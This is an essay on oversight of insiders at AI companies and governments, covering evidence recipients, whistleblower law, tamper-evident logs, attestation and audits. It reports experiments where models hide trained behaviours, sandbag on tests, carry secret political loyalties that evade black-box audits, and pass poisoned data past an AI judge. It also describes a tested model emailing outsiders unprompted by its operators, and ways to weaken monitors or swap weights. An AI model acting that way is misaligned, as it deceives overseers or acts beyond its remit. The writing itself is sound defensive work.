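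The owners were also richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars might not have impressed them. McMillan and Zoido doubt that this explains the whole difference, because the channels were heavily in debt. Even so, the prices partly reflect how replaceable each recipient was, as well as how much harm each could do.

An insider's chance of success depends heavily on how the recipients of the evidence make decisions. Suppose, for illustration, that an insider has an independent 0.8 chance of winning over each of five recipients. If they are judges who decide by majority, the insider needs at least three of them, and the chance of that is about 0.94. If they are editors, any of whom can publish alone, the insider needs all five, and the chance falls to 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

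Channel N, a cable station, was the only television channel that Montesinos didn't bribe. It had only tens of thousands of viewers and belonged to a newspaper whose owners valued its reputation. That newspaper and a few other publications also kept criticising the government, but Montesinos seems to have thought they had too few readers to be worth bribing. On 14 September 2000 an opposition congressman played reporters a tape of Montesinos bribing a politician. Nobody knows how the tape got out of Montesinos's office. Channel N broadcast it repeatedly until the bribed channels showed it too, and the government collapsed.

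Montesinos had made such tapes to control the people in them. They also meant that Fujimori couldn't safely fire him. An auditor who is the only outsider with a record of the chief executive's misconduct could similarly sell it or use it as a threat. A second recipient makes blackmail much less attractive, because the first can no longer guarantee that the misconduct will stay secret.

### Voters who know and stay loyal

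Montesinos had lost once the tape was on television, but other leaders have survived worse publicity. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) tested how many American voters would abandon a candidate for undemocratic conduct. They showed pairs of invented candidates with randomly chosen parties and policies to a nationally representative sample. Some candidates also held positions that violated democratic principles such as free elections or checks and balances.

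Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 11.7 percent of their vote share. The loss was only 3.5 percent when the candidates had the combinations of party and policy usual in real elections. Only 13.1 percent of respondents would desert their own party's candidate over an undemocratic position if that meant voting for the other party. Democrats and Republicans were about equally inclined to excuse their own side.

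Respondents punished extramarital affairs and underpaid taxes more severely than undemocratic practices. Most could correctly identify undemocratic practices, so ignorance doesn't explain this, and they cared more about other things.

Graham and Svolik's model shows why division makes it worse. With a single policy issue, a voter's satisfaction with a candidate is

−α(x − c)² − δM

Here x is the policy the voter wants, c is the candidate's policy and α is how much the voter cares about policy. M is 1 if the candidate is undemocratic and 0 otherwise, and δ is how much the voter minds that. Suppose voters are spread evenly along a policy scale from 0 to 10, with α = 1 and δ = 4. If the candidates stand at 4 and 6, and the one at 6 is undemocratic, that candidate loses the voters between 5 and 6, a tenth of the total. If they stand at 1 and 9, the undemocratic candidate at 9 loses only the voters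 between 5 and 5.25, a fortieth of the total. Voters care equally about democracy in both contests, but in the second they would have to accept a far less appealing policy to defend it.

Invented candidates are only a rough guide, so Graham and Svolik also studied a real election. In 2017, one of the two main candidates in a Montana special election assaulted a journalist the day before the vote. People who voted by post had already sent in their ballots, so the researchers could compare them with people who voted on election day. Only voters in politically moderate precincts punished the assault by voting across party lines.

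Public evidence may therefore do little against a popular leader. Shareholders who have grown rich and customers who like the product may support an AI company's chief executive much as a party's voters support its leader.

### Inspectors who can be fired

The public may not care enough about evidence of wrongdoing, so governments employ people to examine it. In the US, inspectors general audit spending and investigate misconduct inside federal departments, and they report to both Congress and the department head. The president can dismiss them, but by law must give Congress 30 days' notice and, since 2022, detailed reasons for each dismissal.

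On 24 January 2025, four days after Donald Trump returned to office, the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email. It gave no advance notice and cited only "changing priorities". Eight of them sued. On 24 September, federal judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals had broken the law but refused to reinstate the eight. She reasoned that the president could give Congress proper notice and lawfully remove them again 30 days later.

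The notice rule worked as tamper evidence, because everyone knew within a day that the president had removed the inspectors without following the law. It failed to protect the inspectors as recipients of evidence, since a ruling eight months later didn't reinstate any of them. Congress could have treated the missing notice as a reason to act, but it did not force their return.

Judges have since considered how far the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution override job protections for other federal employees. Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge* that Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, ruled in October that such "Article II" firings violate the separation of powers and civil service law. In December another judge let a dismissed immigration judge's challenge go ahead, according to Wagner's *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration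 judge* (2026). These employees have different legal protections from inspectors general, and the question isn't settled. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* reported in August that an appeals court would consider the dismissal of two other immigration judges in the fall.

A stronger rule would delay an inspector's dismissal until the notice period ended and send the inspector's open files to Congress on the day of the notice, so firing the inspector would not keep the evidence from Congress.

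### Ten possible recipients

The best recipient depends on which organisation the insider runs. The table compares how ten possible recipients fare against a chief executive and against a head of government.

| Recipient | Main strength | Weak point against a chief executive | Weak point against a head of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Can dismiss the chief executive | Gets most of its information from the executive | Has no authority over the government |
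| Staff | See things that no log records | Need their jobs | May face prosecution for disclosing secrets |
| Outside auditor | Has technical skill and its own copies | The company pays its fees | The government can withhold secret material |
| Regulator | Can demand records and impose penalties | May be slow or lack experts | Often answers to the suspect |
| Legislature | Can hold public hearings and change the law | Rarely acts quickly | The leader's party may have a majority |
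| Court | Can issue binding orders | Acts only when someone brings a case | Needs officials to carry out its orders |
| Press | Can tell everyone at once | Struggles to check technical claims | Owners may depend on government favours |
| Rival companies | Understand the technology and want to object | Gain from exaggerating | May want government contracts |
| Public | Can boycott, protest and vote | May not understand or care | Often puts party first |
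| AI system | Can read every session at once | The executive may control its training | The government may run it |

A regulator may be the most useful recipient when a company is at fault, but the least useful when the president is at fault. An AI company that sells to the government can't investigate its own chief executive with much confidence, but it may be able to notice a customer's misuse and cut off the service.

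Boards seem well placed to receive the evidence because they can dismiss the executive. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines the use of internal auditors, who work for the company but report directly to the board, so bad news doesn't have to pass through the executive. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking how they manage the most serious risks. The board or an equivalent body must receive the results, but each company decides who does the checking.

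Gomez and colleagues favour combining a chief auditor inside the company with outside specialists. Internal auditors can see sensitive material with less risk of a leak, while outsiders are more independent. Gomez and colleagues also note an earlier warning that real independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving companies led by their founders. The arrangement works as a check on the chief executive only if the board alone can hire, pay and dismiss the chief auditor, and if the chief executive doesn't choose the board.

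Even a board with the formal power to dismiss a chief executive may be unable to make the dismissal last, justified or not, if it can't show its evidence to the people it depends on. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave few details. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors had agreed to go. A law firm's review later found that his conduct hadn't required his removal.

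### Employees and whistleblower law

Employees sometimes hear about misconduct that is never logged, as the South Korean support chief did when he was told to delete the commanders' records. A company can also punish employees more easily than it can punish an auditor.

California has the most specific American protection for whistleblowers. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel and share its reports with officers and directors every quarter. They needn't share a report with an officer or director accused in it, which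 is sensible because the accused may be the chief executive.

But SB 53 covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It also counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage through particular kinds of incident. An ordinary administrator who sees the chief executive pause the usage log might not be a covered employee, and the pause might not amount to a catastrophic risk. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, points out that employees who lose their jobs after raising AI safety concerns may also be able to sue under broader laws in California and New York.

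There is no equivalent federal law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect workers who tell regulators or Congress about AI security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or serious dangers that a company has failed to address. Existing federal schemes mostly reward reports about other offences. The SEC can pay a whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, but Debevoise reports that its awards fell to $60 million in the 2025 financial year. The Justice Department pays only for misconduct it didn't already know about, which gives an employee a reason to go to prosecutors before telling the company.

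In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects people who report inside their organisation or to an authority. It also protects people who go public in some circumstances, for example if the authority fails to act in time or may be colluding with the offender. The EU's AI Office has had its own confidential reporting channel since November 2025.

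These whistleblower laws mostly help after the retaliation. If a fired employee wins a lawsuit two years later, the executive has still kept them out of the company for that time. Davidson and colleagues treat whistleblower protection as a failsafe for when other kinds of transparency break down. It will also protect fewer people if companies replace the staff who might have spoken up.

### AI systems that report misuse

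Davidson and colleagues also propose that AI systems alert independent outsiders if someone asks them for help with a coup. A monitoring system could read every session as it happened, and nobody could bribe it.

An executive might be able to stop a model from reporting its user. A model without guardrails may have lost any disposition to report, and the executive could have engineers train that disposition out of other models or block their messages. It would be safer for the auditor to run a separate monitoring model on the auditor's own copy of the log, although this still relies on somebody recording the session.

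False alarms are the other difficulty. In safety tests Anthropic published in May 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed outsiders about apparent fraud when testers had told it to take bold action and given it the means. Anthropic warned that this could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information. An executive could plant fake evidence to embarrass a rival, or set off so many false alarms that people stopped listening.

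Suppose a company has a million sessions a year, and ten of them are serious misuse. A monitor detects nine of the ten but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It will send about 1,009 alerts, fewer than 1 percent of them real. If each alert takes fifteen minutes to check, one auditor can check the whole year's alerts in about six weeks. That workload is manageable, but sending every alert straight to the police would be a serious mistake. The monitor can screen far more sessions than people can, but an auditor needs to judge which alerts are real.

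### Evidence that can't be made public

Some evidence is too dangerous to publish. A log of the guardrail-free model might contain instructions for a cyberattack, or reveal trade secrets to a rival. For such cases Davidson and colleagues want several trusted groups to receive it:

- a significant number of employees at the AI developer
- officials in the executive branch
- members of the legislature, including several from every major party
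- expert bodies, such as AI safety institutes and independent auditors

Where possible, they would add academics, allied countries, civil society representatives and journalists. They would also give independent auditors enough access to check that the information is accurate and that any redactions are justified. Otherwise an executive could redact evidence of misconduct and cite national security as the reason.

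A longer list of recipients is harder to capture, but leaks become more likely. If each recipient has a 5 percent chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 14 percent with three recipients and 40 percent with ten. Recipients don't all need the same material, though. A log's fingerprint reveals nothing useful about its contents, so a rival company or a newspaper could safely hold one. Legislators might receive a notice that twelve hours of entries are missing, and only the auditor would need to see the sessions.

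More recipients also mean more people who can raise a false alarm. In the next table, each recipient is assumed to act independently, with a 0.5 chance of responding to real misuse and a 0.05 chance of raising a false alarm during a year. Recipients won't act independently if the insider can put pressure on several at once.

| Who must respond | Chance of a response to real misuse | Chance of a false alarm in a year |
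|---|---|---|
| One recipient, acting alone | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Any one of three | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| At least two of three | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| Any one of ten | 0.999 | 0.40 |

Requiring two of three recipients to agree nearly eliminates false alarms, but real misuse is then no more likely to get a response than with a single recipient. An insider can also block action by capturing two people instead of three. A reader of Appel's post suggested a similar compromise for elections: witnesses from at least three parties would each attach their own seal, so a losing candidate couldn't overturn the result by falsely claiming that one seal had broken.

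It makes sense for an AI company to require more recipients to agree to an action when a mistake would do more harm. Any one recipient could suspend the guardrail-free model for two days, because a false alarm would do little damage. Extending the suspension or publishing the log's contents could require two.

### The smallest adequate set

Two recipients are too few. An auditor and a regulator would cover most of the six requirements against an ordinary chief executive. But a chief executive who is friendly with the president might neutralise the regulator, leaving only the auditor, who can't order anyone to stop. Three recipients seems to be the minimum: one who can interpret the evidence, one who can stop the insider, and one with a reason to speak if the other two stay silent.

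If the suspect is a chief executive, the evidence could go to an outside auditor, a regulator with the power to suspend use of the model, and a legislative committee whose minority members can act without the majority's permission. If the suspect is a head of government, the regulator may work for them, so an AI supplier that can cut off the service could take its place, and opposition legislators should replace the committee. Any of these recipients could go to court. If an alarm goes unanswered, a recipient can tell the press and the public without revealing what the log contains.

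The choice of three recipients is a judgement, and Davidson and colleagues would require more. Three is enough only if the recipients are hard to capture together, so no one person should be able to appoint or dismiss two of them. Each should get the evidence directly, at the same time as the others, and know that the others have it. If the auditor has to pass it on, the insider needs to win over only the auditor. If somebody dismisses one of the three, the other two should receive that recipient's files the same day.

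## What AI developers and governments can record

Even three well-chosen recipients are useful only if they receive records. In the hypothetical company, those records have mostly been the usage log, but an insider at an AI developer can do harm in several ways. The chief executive might use the guardrail-free model without leaving a record, weaken the monitoring, swap a model's weights for another set, or have engineers train a secret loyalty into a model.

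### Unrecorded use

Davidson and colleagues suggest letting staff use guardrail-free models only through an interface that logs their activity. A company could also create such a model only for a particular safety test and delete it afterwards, so an executive would have none to use between tests.

Log entries must contain enough information for an auditor to judge whether anyone broke the rules. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. It describes a log that shows an agent queried a database but omits both the query and the answer. A single missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. If two officers must approve each session but the entries have no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell from the log whether anyone broke that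 rule, even if the log is perfectly preserved.

Tamper-evident logging can be fast enough that speed is a poor reason to go without it. Nian and colleagues report tests in which checking each action beforehand and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Yet only two of the existing approaches they surveyed kept tamper-evident records.

The first of the five conditions, that something records the act, is the weakest here. An administrator can copy the model to a machine outside the logged interface. Staff can also make a new model without guardrails by fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further on selected examples. Davidson and colleagues point out that technical staff do this all the time for ordinary research. They suggest logging all fine-tuning or automatically testing every resulting model, but consider the problem unsolved.

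A second set of records would help, as the written logs did when CIA inspectors found blank interrogation tapes. Large models need expensive chips, and the software that assigns those chips to jobs logs their use separately. If 64 chips were busy for a week and the usage log shows no sessions on them, the auditor can ask why. The executive could call it a research run, but would then have to make the two sets of records agree.

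### Weakened monitoring

An executive may find it easier to weaken the monitoring than to evade it. Suppose a monitor scores each session from 0 to 100 and sends an alert at 70. Raising the threshold to 90 deletes no records and looks like routine tuning.

Banerjee and Aarne address a similar problem with the filters that screen training data. They recommend requiring several people to approve any change to a filter and keeping a tamper-proof log of the changes. They also suggest canary tests, in which staff plant samples they know to be malicious and check whether the filter catches them. If the filter starts missing them, someone may have degraded it.

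An outside auditor could test the usage monitor in the same way, with 20 fake misuse sessions a month. If the monitor normally catches 90 percent and then catches only nine of the 20, the probability of that happening by chance is less than one in a million. The weak point is getting the evidence to a recipient, so the results have to go straight to the auditor. Inside the company, the monitoring team would be the ones to notice a failing monitor, and the executive can reassign them.

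### Fingerprints of a model's weights

A model's weights are stored as files, so the hash functions that protect a log can also fingerprint a model. Davidson and colleagues recommend taking the fingerprint immediately after training, saving it in several safe places and checking regularly that the model still matches. Banerjee and Aarne see this as the most promising defence against a model swap, in which someone separately trains a poisoned model and substitutes it for the real one.

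Suppose training ends on Friday and the auditor receives the fingerprint that evening. If an engineer swaps the weights on Saturday, Sunday's check will fail. But if the engineer trained a secret loyalty into the model on Thursday, the fingerprint was taken from an already compromised model, and later checks will pass as long as the weights haven't changed since Friday.

The fingerprint also covers only the weights, not the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a developer gives a model. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a malicious prompt could contain the phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour, so the auditor should hold a fingerprint of the prompt too. Legitimate updates change the fingerprint, so a swap can pass for an update unless the company registers each new version with the auditor beforehand.

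It is harder to ensure that someone measures the right file. An administrator could run the poisoned model while sending the auditor the fingerprint of the clean one, which is still on disk. So for a swap, too, the weakest condition is that something records the act. Ideally, Banerjee and Aarne would have the hardware take the measurement.

### Hardware attestation

In hardware attestation, a chip measures the software that a machine loads and signs the result with a key that the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a large system built on this idea, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. It works roughly like this:

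1. Apple lists the fingerprints of all the software that its servers run in a public append-only log.
2. Each server proves, with a signed measurement, which software it is running.
3. The user's phone compares the measurement with the public log.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers with listed software can read it.

An Apple executive who wanted the company's servers to copy people's requests would have to either list the spying software publicly or run unlisted software, and phones would not send requests to servers running it. Apple also promises to publish the listed software within 90 days, so outsiders might have to wait up to three months to find out what a program does. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reports that the company has released tools and a virtual laboratory for inspecting the software. Administrators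 cannot log in to the servers remotely, and an observer from outside Apple monitors the hardware checks.

The system works because the phone belongs to someone who wants protection from the operator. In the hypothetical company, the executive is both the user and the operator's boss, and doesn't want that protection, so the company would have to give an outsider a key. For example, it could encrypt the guardrail-free model and have the auditor's computer release the decryption key only to machines that prove they are running the logging software. This would prevent an administrator from running the model on an unlogged machine, unless somebody had kept an unencrypted copy from training.

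Apple also uses attestation for nearly the opposite purpose. Its servers keep no user data after they answer a request, and the company deliberately left out general-purpose logging. Attestation can prove whether a machine runs a logger, but it doesn't record what anyone asked.

All this depends on the chip keeping its key secret. In 2025, several academic teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat protections built into Intel and AMD processors by attaching cheap equipment to the server's memory. In some cases they extracted the keys that sign attestations, which would let an unprotected machine pass for a protected one. The chipmakers generally don't promise to withstand physical attacks, because they reasonably assume that data centres have locks and guards. But an insider who runs the company that owns the data centre can have the guards let someone in. Even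 then, attestation means that the executive needs a technician with tools, who will probably wonder what the job is for, rather than just an administrator who types a command.

A company can reduce this risk by putting the machines in another company's building. In June 2026 Apple announced that it would run some of its AI requests on Google's servers, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says this is the system's first use of third-party data centres. The servers combine security features from Intel, NVIDIA and Google, and Neowin's *Apple is expanding Private Cloud Compute beyond its own data centers* reports that Apple and Google have added protections beyond the usual ones. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has also brought in DigiCert, a certificate company, to provide attestation independent of Google's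 own. An Apple insider who wanted to tamper with these machines would need help from someone at Google. The hypothetical company could likewise rent the computers for its guardrail-free model from a cloud firm that doesn't answer to its chief executive.

### The cost of recording training

An auditor needs a record of the training to catch a loyalty that was in the model before anyone took its fingerprint. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps. Banerjee and Aarne list what a full record might include for each step: the weights before and after, the calculated adjustments, the settings, the random numbers and the batch of data. They expect keeping such a record to create major storage bottlenecks.

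Suppose a model has a trillion weights at two bytes each, so that one copy fills 2 terabytes, and training takes 100,000 steps. Saving the weights at every step would take 200,000 terabytes. Saving them every 1,000 steps would take only 200 terabytes, and the company could still send the auditor a 32-byte fingerprint for every step, which would total about 3.2 megabytes.

The auditor could then choose one stretch of 1,000 steps, rerun it from the saved copy with the recorded data, and check whether the result matches the original. Each rerun costs about 1 percent of the original computing bill. If someone tampered with just one stretch, an auditor who can afford five reruns has only a 5 percent chance of choosing it. Training also rarely repeats exactly, even with the same data, so a mismatch may be innocent. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want more research on training runs that others can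 replicate.

Even a perfect rerun proves only that the recorded data produced these weights. If the insider hid the loyalty in the data, the rerun will reproduce it, and the auditor still has to find it. Banerjee and Aarne start from an experiment in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. They then consider a model trained on 100 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), with a filter that removes 99.9 percent of any poison. An attacker would need 287 million poisoned tokens, or about 0.00029 percent of the total, to get enough past the filter. The estimate assumes that the experiment's result, from models with up to 13 billion weights, also holds for one with 5 trillion.

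Davidson and colleagues also propose giving auditors the training code, its full change history and, if possible, logs from researchers' own computers. Building a sophisticated secret loyalty into a model may require unusual code, which could be easier to spot than a few strange documents among billions in the training data.

### Experiments on finding hidden aims

In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams of auditors searched a model for a hidden aim, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, auditors succeeded only with access to the weights and training data, and the team that could only question the model failed. Davidson and colleagues count four successful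 teams with access to the training data, but *AuditBench*'s count of three is probably right because Marks is one of its co-authors.

In a much larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models with hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of attempts when the investigator could only chat. The best tool, which had the model continue many different pieces of text, raised this to 58.0 percent. On the hardest type of model, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 percent.

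Tools that examined the models' internal workings helped with some of the easier models but tended to hurt with the harder ones. This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment, where teams with more access did better, but none of these tools gave the investigator the training data. The investigator was also a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and often failed to follow up good leads, so a stronger one might do better.

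False accusations are a problem too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an experiment led by the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors examined five models, two of which secretly underperformed on tests. After 160 hours, the auditors had judged only one model correctly. They missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly accused the three others, partly because the opposing team had given those three odd quirks, such as overusing double negatives. When the auditors were allowed to train the models, they got two right. An executive could plant similar quirks to wear out an auditor.

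Training the flawed models on a single correct answer restored their full performance, so a developer may be able to remove a hidden flaw without knowing which models have it. But this method requires a known correct answer, and there is no obvious equivalent for a secret loyalty.

#### Models loyal to one politician

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the case of a disloyal executive. Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes to favour a particular politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it behaved normally. The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 1 percent of conversations involving a different politician.

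Auditors then tried five ways of questioning the models, 30 times each. They also tested versions in which harmless conversations made up most of the training data.

| What the auditor knew | Attempts that revealed the loyalty | Same, with diluted training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden aims | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| What triggers this loyalty | 0% | 0% |
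| Which politician it favours | 0 to 17% | 0 to 3% |

These are rates per attempt, and an auditor needs only one clear success, so the last row is less discouraging than it looks. The 17 percent means that five of 30 direct questions exposed the loyalty. Few people at an AI company could order such a loyalty, and an auditor can test each name. With diluted data, though, the best method worked once in 30 attempts, and most methods never worked. If the auditor has no suspects, testing 50 people with 40 possible triggers, 20 times each, would take 40,000 conversations.

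Screening the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate 100 random conversations from each set. In the set where one in eight conversations was poisoned, five of the seven that got the highest rating were poisoned. In the set where one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three that got the highest rating was. A sample of 100 from the first set should contain about 12 poisoned conversations, so the monitor probably gave the highest rating to fewer than half of them. An insider would also poison a much smaller share than one in 32, and might disguise the poisoned conversations. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned data got past an AI judge that had been told exactly how the attack worked.

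For a secret loyalty, the condition least likely to be met is that the recipient understands the evidence. A company could record every step of training, keep the record safe and give all of it to an auditor, who might still not see what was wrong.

### Government logs and zero data retention

A government that uses AI has an advantage over a company because the law already restricts what officials may do with government records. Forethought proposes that Congress require comprehensive logs of government AI use and designate them as federal records. Software would flag suspicious behaviour to an oversight body, ideally a congressional committee or a body like the court that supervises foreign-intelligence surveillance.

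Officials can't lawfully destroy federal records without approval from the National Archives. The Iran-Contra messages helped to settle how this applies to computers. In 1993, in a lawsuit over White House email, a federal appeals court held that printing a message wasn't enough, because the printout could leave out details such as who had received it. A similar rule for AI would presumably cover the prompt, the answer and the user's identity. But the same court later ruled that the National Security Council, where North and Poindexter had worked, wasn't an agency, so its records come under a separate law that gives the president more control over them. Unless Congress explicitly covers the White House, the logs of people working closest to a president could have the weakest protection.

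Government contracts create another obstacle. Forethought notes that they often require zero data retention, so the AI supplier must not keep the prompts or the answers. Agencies reasonably don't want their secrets stored on a company's servers. But the supplier then can't review past use, and any record that does exist belongs to the agency under suspicion, as the Korean secure-phone server did.

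The supplier can still build refusals into the model, because these work while the model is handling the request. But it can no longer look back over many sessions, and Davidson and colleagues warn that some patterns of misuse might show up only that way.

Someone other than the supplier could keep the record. For example, the agency could send an encrypted copy of its log to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, while the supplier kept only a daily fingerprint of the log. The supplier would hold no secrets, but the agency still couldn't rewrite the log without being noticed. The contract would have to permit this, and for military and intelligence work the GAO would need staff with the right clearances.

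Somebody also has to test the models themselves. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that every institution now able to evaluate them belongs to the executive branch, which has no incentive to look for loyalties to itself. It wants Congress to set up an evaluator in the GAO or a similarly independent body. An AI company under pressure to plant a loyalty could then reply that it couldn't do so undetected. Experimental results so far suggest this would be true only if the evaluator could see the training data.

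### More records and fewer witnesses

AI systems can leave much better records than people do. Two officials can plan something on a walk without leaving a record, but AI agents that work together usually have to exchange messages that software can save. Forethought argues that AIs are in principle far more auditable than humans, because they think out loud and other AI systems can check what they write. That advantage would shrink if models did more of their reasoning without writing it down. Taylor and colleagues directly trained their test models to underperform, so the models' written reasoning contained no scheming for a monitor to catch.

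But Forethought also warns that once AI has replaced the staff, nobody will be left to refuse an unlawful order or carry it out slowly. Davidson and colleagues imagine the chief executive of an AI company telling an AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, without any other human knowing. If obedient software had done the support chief's job in Seoul, there would have been nobody in that post to tell a court about the deletion order.

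To compare the two effects, suppose a plan needs ten employees, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of stopping it by refusing to help or reporting it. The company also has a log whose evidence leads to timely action 13 percent of the time, as in the first set of invented figures for the five conditions. The company then replaces nine of the ten employees with AI.

| Arrangement | Chance that someone stops the plan |
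|---|---|
| Ten employees and the ordinary log | 0.48 |
| One employee and the ordinary log | 0.17 |
| One employee and a log that always records the act, survives and reaches a recipient | 0.38 |

In this example, even a nearly ideal log doesn't fully replace nine people who were each very likely to go along with the plan. The main reason is that the nine people made their decisions independently, while an executive can make the whole log fail by changing one setting.

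AI systems might also refuse, and Davidson and colleagues want developers to train them not to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. But a thousand copies of one model are likely to make the same decision, so an executive who gets past one refusal will probably get past them all. Using models from several developers would make those decisions somewhat more independent. Automation replaces staff who could act as witnesses with a log that the organisation's leader can control, so on balance it makes oversight easier only if an outsider receives the records before the staff leave.

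### What the law required in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help the police, to record events automatically. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, the logs must include when each use began and ended and who verified the result. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for these uses until as late as December 2027.

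They would do little about the chief executive. The high-risk categories depend on what a system is for, and they don't include private use of a guardrail-free model inside an AI company. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which is where a head of government could do the most damage. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for protecting models against insiders, but lets signatories choose much of the method.

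California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers, including by people inside the company. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A chief executive can weaken both duties, because the executive may decide what counts as authorised and the company writes its own summaries. SB 53 doesn't require developers to log who used the guardrail-free model, or to keep a copy of such a log outside the company.

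So the hypothetical company would have to adopt most of the measures in this section voluntarily, or because a customer insisted.

### The hypothetical company with better records

Suppose a large customer does insist. The company keeps its five safeguards, changes each of them, and adds a training record.

| Safeguard | What the company changes | What the executive now has to do | What could still go unnoticed |
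|---|---|---|---|
| Access approval | One of the two approvals must come from outside the company | Deceive or win over an outsider | A session approved for a false purpose |
| Usage log | The auditor releases the model's decryption key only to machines that run the logger | Get an unencrypted copy, or have someone attack the hardware | Use of a copy that somebody kept from training |
| Monitoring team | The auditor plants fake misuse and sees the results directly | Weaken the monitor without affecting the tests | Misuse unlike anything in the tests |
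| Release-signing key | The auditor must hold the fingerprint of each new model and system prompt before release | Register the secret version | A loyalty that was there before the fingerprint |
| Log fingerprint | The auditor receives a numbered entry every minute and an encrypted copy of the full log | Explain any gap within minutes | False entries, and anything done on other machines |
| Training record (new) | The auditor holds step fingerprints and can inspect the data and code | Hide the loyalty in data that looks harmless | Well-disguised poison |

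At the start, the executive could have the log paused and use the model for a week, and every fingerprint would still match. Now the auditor's office would learn of a pause within minutes. The easiest remaining way to use the model secretly is probably to have an engineer save a copy during training and run it on spare chips. That requires a willing engineer and a false explanation for the chips, and it has to begin before the model is finished. Training a loyalty into the model is still the act the auditor is most likely to miss.
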